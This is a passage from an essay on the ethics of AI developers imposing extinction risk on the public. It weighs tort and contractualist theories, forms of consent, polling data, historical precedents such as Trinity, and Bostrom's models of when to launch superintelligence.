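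The law of accidents has a version of this idea. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) contrasts two ways of deciding who should pay for an injury. The first depends on whether the risk was reasonable. The second, which he thinks protects individuals better, depends on how the risks that the two parties impose on each other compare. Two careful drivers who pass on the road impose about the same risk on each other, so neither owes the other anything for an accident that was no one's fault. Someone who flies a light aircraft over a village imposes a risk on the people below that they don't impose on him.

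Under Fletcher's test, rival AI developers are like the two drivers, because each exposes the other to much the same danger, and the public is like the village. The test therefore explains why a developer may have no complaint against a competitor even though the public has a complaint against both. But it determines who should pay after an injury, not who may take the risk. The aircraft is allowed to fly even if its operator must pay for any injuries it causes in the village.

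Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the test. He finds no convincing moral reason why a one-sided risk should matter in itself, and argues that two other considerations override it: which party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Even if he is right, the first consideration does little to help the company's case, because the company can avoid the danger by not training the system, while a third party can do nothing to avoid it. Who benefits is more disputed.

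In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) also tries to give due weight to the person who takes the risk. He holds that each of us has a right not to face risks of serious harm from others without sufficient reasons, and a right, within limits, to put others at some risk. He separates risks according to which of these rights a general rule would damage more. A ban on driving would restrict people's freedom too much, so everyone may drive within limits. A general permission to impose a 10% risk of death on others would destroy their security, so anyone who wants to impose such a risk must first give sufficient reasons. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström also wanted.

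### Prospects and complaints

The theory most likely to permit the AI system is a form of contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version. Scanlon's version compares individuals' objections one at a time, so a million people's small inconveniences don't together outweigh one person's death.

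Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections to a risk. On the ex ante view, which Johann Frick has defended, they consider each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small chance of death gives someone only a small objection. On the ex post view, they consider the objections of whoever is actually harmed, without discounting them because the harm was unlikely.

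The ex ante view allows driving, because access to roads improves nearly everyone's prospects by more than the danger worsens them. The ex post view has trouble allowing it, because somebody will certainly die on the roads, and her complaint seems much stronger than any commuter's complaint about having to walk. Scanlon answers that people can demand reasonable precautions from one another, but that a principle demanding more would be too confining. This justifies careful driving, but it would be less help to a company that started training before it knew what precautions would be adequate.

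Whether the ex ante view allows the AI system depends on what people stand to gain. Suppose that only expected years of life matter and that a catastrophe would kill everyone at once. The table compares three people in two cases, one where success would add ten years to an ordinary life and one where it would add only five. In both cases, success would cure the patient, who would then live another 40 years.

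| Person | Years left without the system | Expected years if success adds ten | Expected years if success adds five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 70 | 72 | 67.5 |
| Middle-aged adult | 40 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Patient with a fatal disease | 1 | 36 | 36 |

With ten extra years, all three have better prospects if the company goes ahead, even with a 10% chance of being killed. The only ex ante complaints are therefore against holding the system back, and all three people have one. If everyone's prospects improved in this way, ex ante contractualism would permit a gamble with the whole of humanity. The section "Two defences: benefits for all and rivals who would build anyway" covers whether they would improve.

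With five extra years, the child loses, because she would need nearly eight to break even. But a simple version of the ex ante view may still permit the system, because it gives priority to the strongest individual claim. The child stands to lose two and a half years and the patient to gain 35, so the patient's claim would prevail even if there were one patient and billions of children. Waiting some years for a system with a 2% risk would raise the child's life expectancy in the ten-year case from 72 years to about 78, but the patient would die before the system was ready.

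Few people would accept that one patient's chance of a cure could justify risking everyone else's life. A contractualist can avoid this result by giving more weight to a claim not to be killed than to a claim to be saved. This addition is sensible, but it means that prospects alone no longer determine what is permissible. It also weakens the argument for permitting the risk in the ten-year case, because the company still imposes a chance of being killed in return for a chance of a longer life.

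The ex ante view also faces more general objections. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, writes that it leads to objectionable rules. A government might, for instance, pick one citizen by lottery each year and force him into fatal medical experiments. If the research saved enough lives, the scheme would improve everyone's prospects before the draw. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that most people drawn to contractualism would find some of the view's implications very hard to accept, and should adopt the ex post approach instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view is callous because it can't explain why victims should be compensated for the harm they suffer and not merely for the risk they ran.

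Switching from the ex ante to the ex post view changes less for AI than for traffic. Traffic is almost certain to kill someone while each person's risk stays small, so it matters greatly whether one considers each person's prospects or the eventual victims. With extinction, the chance that a given person dies is the same as the chance that anyone does. If the ex post view discounts a possible victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victims, a 10% risk of extinction leads to a 90% discount, as it does on the ex ante view. If it doesn't discount the complaint, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction may be enough to forbid the system. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under, so people could object to having lived under a 10% risk even if the system turned out to be safe.

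*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting complaints by the objective risk, meaning the real chance of harm rather than anyone's estimate of it. This is hard to apply to AI, because the developers' 10% estimate may only reflect their ignorance. The training method might be almost certain to produce a safe system, which would make people's complaints very weak. But it might also be almost certain to produce a deadly one, which would make them nearly as strong as they could be, and nobody could tell which was true before the company went ahead.

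### How far the theories agree

All of these theories can allow careful driving, though the ex post view does so less easily. If training the system carries a 10% risk of extinction, a limit on probability and Smith's combined view both count against it. So does Hansson's demand for a fair exchange, unless the benefits are large and widely shared enough to meet it. None of these theories depends on the developer's values. A developer that trains the system because it accepts risks of up to 25% violates a probability limit of one in 500,000 just as clearly as one that does so because it misjudged the odds. The third step of the argument, that reasonable value differences give nobody authority over other people's lives, therefore doesn't depend on any one theory of rights being correct.

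The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Philosophers built these theories to allow driving and forbid Russian roulette, so they also tend to forbid something so much like Russian roulette. The theories disagree when the risk is lower. At one in a million, many probability limits would let the company go ahead, while Smith's test might not, and the risk would still count as one-sided under Fletcher's.

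### A danger that everyone shares

Someone could accept all this for ordinary dangers but object that extinction is different because it affects everyone alike. The company hasn't singled anyone out, as it would by dumping waste in a poor district, and its own directors would die with everyone else. If no one is worse off than anyone else, the objection goes, the company has wronged no one in particular.

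Equal exposure does answer the complaint that a company has sacrificed some people to protect others, a common and justified complaint about polluting factories. But the pond and river example shows that spreading a danger more widely doesn't make it disappear. If pouring poison into a pond wrongs the one neighbour who uses it, pouring enough into a river to put a million people at the same individual risk wrongs all of them. And while nobody could say in advance which people along the river would be harmed, the victims of an extinction are known in advance because it would kill everyone.

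People who face the same probability of dying do not necessarily face the same loss. A child would lose more years of life than a sixty-year-old chief executive, and would have lived fewer.

The main fault in the objection is that people can be equally exposed to a risk without having an equal say in it. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting the people involved in a risk by whether they are exposed to it, benefit from it or decide on it. One person can have more than one of these roles, and a developer's directors have all three. Most other people are exposed and may benefit, but they don't decide. Suppose a ferry captain sails into a storm to win a bet, despite his passengers' protests. He is as likely to drown as they are, and he may have promised them a share of the winnings. The danger to himself shows that he is sincere about the odds,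 but it doesn't give him their permission, and they could fairly complain even if he brought them safely into port.

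## Who could consent on behalf of everyone

Häggström imagines a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks whether to try it, and a "no" from a passenger is enough to stop him. Eight billion people can't settle a question this way, so a developer who wants their permission must either claim that they have already given it implicitly or find an institution that can give it for them.

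### Informed consent and the veto

Medicine has the most developed practice of asking for consent first. Doctors once decided for their patients, assuming that "doctor knows best". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this approach gave way during the twentieth century to an ethos of putting patients in charge of their own care. For research, the rule comes from the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. It calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Consent counts only if the doctor discloses the risks and the patient understands them, is competent to decide, is under no pressure, and is able to refuse and leave.

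A developer could meet few of these conditions. It can't disclose the size of the risk, because its own staff are guessing. Nobody can withdraw from a risk of extinction, so a person who refuses is exposed to the same danger as one who agrees. Some people would certainly refuse, and even one in a million would be about 8,000 people.

Hansson, who proposed the test of fair exchanges of risk, thinks that attempts to extend informed consent from clinics to engineering projects fail. If each affected person has a veto, no large project will go ahead. If they don't, some people will have to live with a project they rejected, and it is misleading to say that they consented. He also objects that informed consent asks the public to accept or reject a finished proposal, when people should help work out the alternatives. This matters for AI because a developer that asked whether people would accept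 a 10% risk would leave out the slower schedules that some of them would prefer.

A universal veto is a poor rule even if it covers only extinction-level risks, so that bridges and power stations could still go ahead. This limited veto looks attractive when the risk is 10%, but it would still apply if the risk fell to one in a billion. One person could then keep a cure from everyone who needed it, or demand almost anything in return for consenting.

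Häggström agrees that individual informed consent doesn't suit decisions on this scale, but he says the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" to proceed. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition held. By October 2026, the data centres that run AI had become prominent in major American races before the midterm elections, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). But opposition to a data centre shows little about how much extinction risk a voter would accept.

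### Using AI as a form of consent

The closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. It would affect everyone alive, and many people could not avoid its effects. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong compares three kinds of consent that might make it legitimate. People give explicit consent by saying yes. Others infer implied or tacit consent from what people do. Hypothetical consent means that people would agree under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone asks them.

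John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume replied that, by the same reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. Hume's reply suggests that silence or compliance counts as consent only if people know it will be taken that way and can refuse without undue hardship.

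Using a chatbot meets neither condition. A student who gets help with an essay has no reason to think she is consenting to superintelligence, and the model she uses isn't capable of causing extinction. Her subscription helps pay for later models that might be, but she would face the same danger if she cancelled, and so does a farmer who has never gone online. At most, her use weakens her own complaint a little, just as a passenger who urged the taxi driver on has less to complain about than the others.

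Another version of implied consent holds that people who drive cars and work on building sites have accepted any other activity that is equally dangerous and equally useful. Wong objects that this argument requires an objective measure of risk and assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across different parts of life. It also leaves the decision to the experts who measure the risk, who can then infer everyone's consent without speaking to anyone. The argument would not help a developer that put the risk at 10%, because people don't accept risks that high in ordinary life, and a builder who faced one would expect a great deal of money and the right to quit.

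Sales of AI products are poor evidence that anyone accepts the danger, though a company might cite them as consent. They are good evidence that users value AI, as the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found, but nobody can buy a safer future separately. A customer who stops paying loses a useful tool and leaves the risk almost unchanged, so even badly frightened people have a reason to keep their subscriptions. Markets also give rich buyers more influence than poor ones and give non-buyers none.

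Anthropic's share offering comes a little closer to real consent. The company had to warn investors about catastrophic and existential risks, and anyone who disliked those risks could decline to buy. But declining protects only an investor's money, and she would still be exposed to a catastrophe.

### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent does not require asking anyone, but it has produced opposite answers depending on how philosophers describe the choosers. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people who pick principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi thought each person should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the option with the best average result.

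Suppose that half the population are children with 70 years left to live and the other half are adults with 40. Without the AI system, Harsanyi's chooser expects 55 years. Suppose also that the system has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise adds ten years to each life. She then expects 58.5 years with the system and accepts the risk. If success adds only five years, she expects 54 and refuses.

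Rawls thought the person choosing should be more careful. He argued that when the probabilities are unreliable and one option could have an outcome nobody could accept, she should choose the option whose worst result is least bad. That rules out the system in both cases. So to find out what people would agree to, we must first decide how cautious they should be, which is what the developers and their critics disagree about.

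It is also unclear why hypothetical agreement should bind anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a man who owns a painting and doesn't know its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. The fact that he would have sold it on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to take it for $100 on Wednesday. If the price was fair, the fairness justifies the sale, and his hypothetical agreement adds nothing. Wong raises the same worry about geoengineering. If the values behind the hypothetical choice provide the justification, it would be more honest to defend those values directly.

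Hypothetical consent works better in an emergency. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she can't ask him and he would die if she waited. AI developers can ask the people they put at risk, though only imperfectly, and have had years to do so.

### What follows from reasonable pluralism

Rawls made better use of disagreement in his later book *Political Liberalism* (1993), which begins with what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. In a free society, people who reason carefully and in good faith still arrive at religious, philosophical and moral views that can't all be true, because the evidence is complex and their different experiences lead them to weigh it differently. Value pluralism about AI is an example. A man whose daughter is dying and a woman who thinks mostly about her great-grandchildren may both be reasonable when they disagree about whether to test AI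 for another year.

Rawls concluded that the state should use force only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse, and that it should justify its most basic decisions with reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies can share. This is called public justification. In private life, people may follow whatever view they hold, so someone who wants to try an untested drug or freeze her brain for future revival does not need anyone else to share her reasons.

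Disagreement therefore supports toleration in religion but a shared procedure for extinction risk. Neighbours with different religions can each worship in their own way. But if one neighbour would accept a 0.1% risk of extinction and the other 10%, they can't each have the level they prefer, because both face the same risk. Unilateral action lets the most risk-tolerant person decide, and a universal veto lets the least risk-tolerant person decide. A majority vote on the highest tolerable risk would instead settle on the median threshold. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the median would be 5% however many people voted.

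Public justification also restricts the reasons a developer can offer. Larry Page's reported view that machine successors are the next step in evolution could not justify the risk to a devout Muslim, or to an atheist who prefers people. For the same reason, a religious conviction that building thinking machines is blasphemous could not justify a ban. Almost everyone can recognise curing disease and staying alive as reasons, but these don't settle how much extinction risk is acceptable, because people who share both can still disagree about how much of one to trade for the other.

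Rawls was writing about governments, which have powers that companies lack, such as the power to arrest people. Applying his view to AI developers still seems fair. He thought that political power needs special justification partly because people are born into a society and can't easily leave it, and a decision about human extinction is even harder to escape. Such a decision also differs from most that companies make without asking the public, such as changing the price of bread.

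A more troublesome objection is that people also disagree reasonably about procedures. Some want referendums, while others prefer elected representatives or a panel of scientists. Wong notes that the kind of consent someone demands usually depends on the political system they favour. Those who want direct participation insist on explicit consent, while defenders of representative government may be satisfied if people accept the institution that decides. No argument about AI will end that debate. But the disagreement does little to justify a developer making the decision itself, because nobody else proposes leaving it to the party that wants to run the risk.

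### What would give an institution authority

For geoengineering, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed replacing individual consent with political legitimacy. On Wong's account of their view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This standard is still demanding, even though it doesn't require everyone to agree. An AI regulator would also need access to what developers know about their own systems and the power to refuse approval, since a body that can only approve isn't making a decision.

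In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, because in other people's place he would ask why OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a fierce polemic against the AI companies, points out that no such elections took place. Altman's question was the right one, but even an elected board would have been a weak safeguard if the company could dissolve it.

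#### A majority that risks a minority's lives

Suppose that 60% of the world's adults vote to accept a 10% risk of extinction. The other 40% could object that a vote can't give away their lives, any more than it could make them slaves. They would be right if voting were simply a way to take things from people. But the majority face the same danger, so they aren't sacrificing others to save themselves, and if the minority prevailed, some of the majority would die of diseases that AI might have cured.

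People have let democracies impose substantial risks of death through conscription. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them as conscripts, and about 405,000 died, or 2.5%. Few people think Congress lacked the authority to draft them, but a theory that forbids any elected government to impose a 1% risk of death would imply that it did. Unlike a vote on AI, however, the draft responded to an attack that had already happened. It also exempted many conscientious objectors from fighting, whereas no one could exempt an objector from extinction. And if the country had been wrong to fight, most of its people would have survived to elect someone else.

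It is probably most reasonable to hold that a majority can authorise some risk, but only well below 10%, at least where the aim is a gain and no comparable threat forces the choice. The theories in "The right not to be put at risk" give reasons for such a limit but don't agree on where it lies.

#### One country deciding for the world

Nearly all of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Under the all-affected principle, which says that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, a US government licence would give a developer no more right to put people in Lagos at risk than approval from the company's own board would.

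National governments can still rightly forbid their own companies to run an extinction-level risk. A ban imposes no such risk on foreigners, though they may lose some benefits or have to wait for them, so a government needs no one's permission to enact it. Permission becomes a problem only when a government wants to allow the risk, because its regulators can consent only on behalf of their own citizens.

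A worldwide body would represent people imperfectly. Many of the governments in the United Nations General Assembly have never won a free election, and each government has one vote whether it rules ten thousand people or more than a billion. An agreement among all these governments would still include far more of those at risk than any national law. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race, but said that practical solutions were needed.

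#### Children and people not yet born

The Nuremberg Code required the subject's own consent, which would have excluded children and people with cognitive impairments from medical research. Kipnis (2012) writes in *Vulnerability in Research Subjects* that this exclusion was too hasty. Parents now decide for their children, within limits. Under American rules, they can enrol a child in a study that offers her no direct benefit only if the risk is at most slightly above minimal. If a treatment might help her, they can accept more risk, but the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good as with the alternatives.

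Whether a parent could accept a 10% risk of extinction for a child therefore depends on what the child would gain. If success added ten years to each life, the child's life expectancy would rise, and the parent might have grounds to agree. If it added only five, the child would lose expected years of life so that other people could benefit. A legislature that acts for children ought to ask the same question before it adds up the benefits to everyone.

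People who have not been born can't consent, and it is unclear what their consent would mean. Choices about AI will affect who meets whom and has children, so they will partly determine which future people exist. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to such consent have confused the debate about altering embryos and give no reason to restrict the practice. The same seems true of AI. Future people matter because of what would happen to them, or because extinction would prevent them from existing. An institution can represent their interests as a trustee does, without claiming that they agreed.

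#### A government as reckless as a company

A state project is also a developer. If a president would accept a 25% risk to beat a rival power, winning an election does not make that threshold reasonable. Voters chose him for many reasons, mostly unconnected with AI. Wong notes that legitimate institutions can make illegitimate decisions. A government that builds the technology and also judges its safety is in the same position as a company that does both. The authority to permit the risk would have to belong to a body the project's leaders don't control, under published rules that courts could enforce. "Regulation, court orders and international duties" covers the bills that would create a licensing body, which need testing against that standard.

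### What people say they want

On the available evidence, the public has not agreed to the risk. Several American polls have asked about the pace of AI, using different wording. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is the most directly about superintelligence, but it calls for some caution because the institute campaigns to stop the race. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC Center poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked about AI in general. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four courses of action that companies might take.

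| Dates | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When to develop superhuman AI | Not until proven safe and controllable, or never: 64%. As quickly as possible: 5% | Future of Life Institute |
| 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | How AI is advancing | Too quickly: 63%. About right: 19%. Not sure: 16%. Too slowly: 2% | Pew Research Center |
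| 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How AI is developing | Too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slow: 8% | Labow |
| Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | What US companies should do | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down: 47% | Quinnipiac University |

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

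These answers don't amount to a demand to end AI, and polls suggest that Truthdig is wrong to think the public would probably shut the whole enterprise down if it could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. When the AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, most preferred safety measures to either a ban or leaving companies unrestricted. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. In June, 43% told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important.

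Support depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% supported holding superhuman AI back, while only 30% in Quinnipiac's supported stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow development instead, and "powerful" covers much more than "superhuman". In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the figures aren't enough to tell which they would choose if they could have only one.

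#### Why a poll is not permission

Even a perfectly worded poll could not authorise a developer. Respondents answer a question somebody else wrote, usually within seconds and without hearing the opposing case. They know that nothing will happen as a direct result, and they cannot attach conditions or hold anyone to them. All of these polls left out everyone outside the United States. After his organisation polled 2,000 Americans in 2025, Aguirre said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added "We did" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

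Polls are much better at showing that consent is missing than that it exists. A company that claims the public has tacitly agreed must explain why most people tell pollsters they want it to slow down. If 70% instead said they were happy for the company to go ahead, that would remove one objection, but the company would still need an institution to weigh the claims of the other 30%.

People are also unsure which institution that should be. In a Fox News poll of American voters, eight in ten wanted careful development, but no option for who should oversee AI won a majority. The technology industry itself got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. The Future of Life Institute's respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to do a good job on AI.

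### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and controllably. More than 32,000 people signed it soon after its release, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Geoffrey Hinton.

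Scientific consensus addresses estimation error, but a company that had satisfied every scientist would still need public buy-in to address differences in values.

The statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public it refers to. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, describes the argument that followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a ban would in practice require a global organisation with nearly unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. A demand can be justified before anyone knows how to meet it, but if only a tyranny could enforce a prohibition, public agreement would not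 make the prohibition safe.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the statement's two conditions. Probably none has, but the inventors of those technologies didn't think they were taking a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. A requirement for public agreement to that kind of risk would not have applied to fire or telephones.

"Buy-in" can also mean support won through marketing, which "consent" cannot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it build AGI. If a company spends heavily on persuading people and says little about the danger, it may get their support without their informed agreement. In medicine, a patient's signature won through advertising would not meet the standard for informed consent.

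### Trinity and the colliders

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, thought this would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that even Nazi slavery would be better than taking the chance, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, that threshold, which a handful of physicists had chosen for everyone else, allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

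The physicists concluded from their calculations that ignition was practically impossible, because the burning air would lose energy to radiation faster than it gained it. They carried out the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, two months after the surrender of Germany, the enemy Compton had in mind. The formal report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller dates from August 1946. It supports the same conclusion but ends by calling further work "highly desirable", since the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström tells the story as if this warning came before the test, which would mean the physicists went ahead in defiance of it. In fact they had already done the calculations, and their conclusion was correct. But nobody outside a secret project could check their work, and nearly all members of the Congress that paid for the bomb knew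 nothing about it.

Häggström compares the physicists' assessment with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research. The two are similar, but the physicists could calculate the result from a theory of how air burns, and AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

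The other case was more public. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating in New York State in 2000, critics asked whether its collisions might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists published reassurances, based partly on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group calculated that the chance of disaster was below one in 50 million.

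The physicist Adrian Kent criticised this reasoning in 2004. With six billion people alive, a bound of one in 50 million allowed 120 expected deaths, and the other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Kent accepted that theory also gave grounds for thinking the collider safe, but he denied that these bounds were reassuring by themselves. By comparison with the rules for radiation hazards, he thought the acceptable chance would be at most about one in a quadrillion a year, and lower if future generations counted. He wanted society to agree on a limit in advance, then have the risk studied well before the experiment, with experts who had no stake in it joining the debate.

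A 10% risk of extinction from AI would be five million times the bound that Kent found too high to be reassuring. Developers have also reversed the order he proposed by building AI before any public body has said how low the risk would have to be, and their own staff produce many of the risk estimates.

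## Two defences: benefits for all and rivals who would build anyway

No public body has approved an extinction-level risk from AI, so a developer who goes ahead needs a justification that doesn't depend on permission. Developers usually argue either that the gamble is good for the people exposed to it, because AI could cure their diseases and lengthen their lives, or that somebody worse will build the technology if they don't.

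### The surgery comparison

The most careful statement of the first defence is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine changes a great deal. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist.

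In its simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average person's expected life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

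which holds for any x below 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before, Bostrom's formula gives 44%, even with the 1,400-year lifespan. The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. On LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter asked about a deal that would kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The deal is better under the model, since it averages out to 42 years per person. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

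His next model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk over time, while people go on dying. Let d be the yearly death rate now, e the rate after a successful launch, and k the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Someone who wants to maximise expected years of life should launch when the risk has fallen to

(d − e)/(d + k).

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, d, at 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 years left. If research cuts the risk by a tenth every year, his formula favours launching once the risk is below 18.6%, so a 10% risk would justify no delay. But a 2.5% death rate means 200 million deaths a year, and the actual figure is only 62 million (170,000 a day), or about 0.8% of humanity. The model assumes a constant chance of dying each year, whereas most people now alive are unlikely to die soon and much likelier to die when they are old. With the actual rate, the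 formula favours waiting until the risk falls to 6.2%. Starting from 10%, that takes about four and a half years, or somewhat less if the population's ageing is included.

Bostrom's more elaborate models often favour some delay too. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a developer has built a sufficiently capable system but before its wide release, because researchers can then test that system directly. He suggests moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could shift the work to less scrupulous developers or become a permanent ban, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

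### What a year's delay costs at 20 and at 80

A simpler calculation shows that older people have more to gain from hurrying. Suppose AI would end ordinary death, and one more year of safety work would remove the extinction risk completely. Someone who cared only about her own survival would want an immediate launch if the extinction risk were lower than her chance of dying during that year. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, that chance in 2023 was 0.04% for an American woman of 20 and 5.6% for a man of 80, or 126 times as high. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) has newer figures for both sexes together, which work out at about 0.08% a year for people in their early twenties and 5.8% for those in their early eighties.

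A year's work would probably not remove the whole risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that even entirely selfish people would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later and developers used the time to learn how to make it safe. The last two columns of the table show a test of this claim, assuming that three years of research would halve a 10% risk.

| American | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of surviving if AI arrives now with a 10% risk | Chance of surviving if AI arrives in three years with a 5% risk |
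|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 20 | 0.04% | 90% | 94.9% |
| Man, 20 | 0.12% | 90% | 94.6% |
| Woman, 50 | 0.30% | 90% | 94.1% |
| Man, 50 | 0.51% | 90% | 93.4% |
| Woman, 80 | 4.1% | 90% | 82.4% |
| Man, 80 | 5.6% | 90% | 78.4% |

On these figures, Carlsmith is right about most people. Waiting improves the odds for American men up to age 65 and women up to 71, and the world's median age is a little over 30. But the result depends on how much the research achieves. If three years of research cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, men over 42 and women over 51 would do better with an immediate launch.

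So no launch date suits everyone. A developer that launches now endangers the young to give the old a chance to live longer, but some of the old will die if it waits until the risk is lower. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner. This is a serious moral argument, because the people who would die waiting matter as much as anyone else. But it concerns how to divide risk between people whose interests conflict, and developers have no special standing to decide that.

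The surgery comparison leaves out this conflict because a patient decides only for himself. An 80-year-old can accept a dangerous operation, but he can't accept that risk for his granddaughter. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also complained that in Bostrom's version a social planner decides when to operate, regardless of the patient's preferences.

Other commenters objected that people also care about their children and about whether humanity survives, and that medical research might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He also said he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people.

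In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. At ordinary mortality rates, an American man of that age has a 92% chance of reaching 65, so a 10% risk of extinction before then would more than double his chance of dying before 65.

### Wealth, longer life and the fear of death

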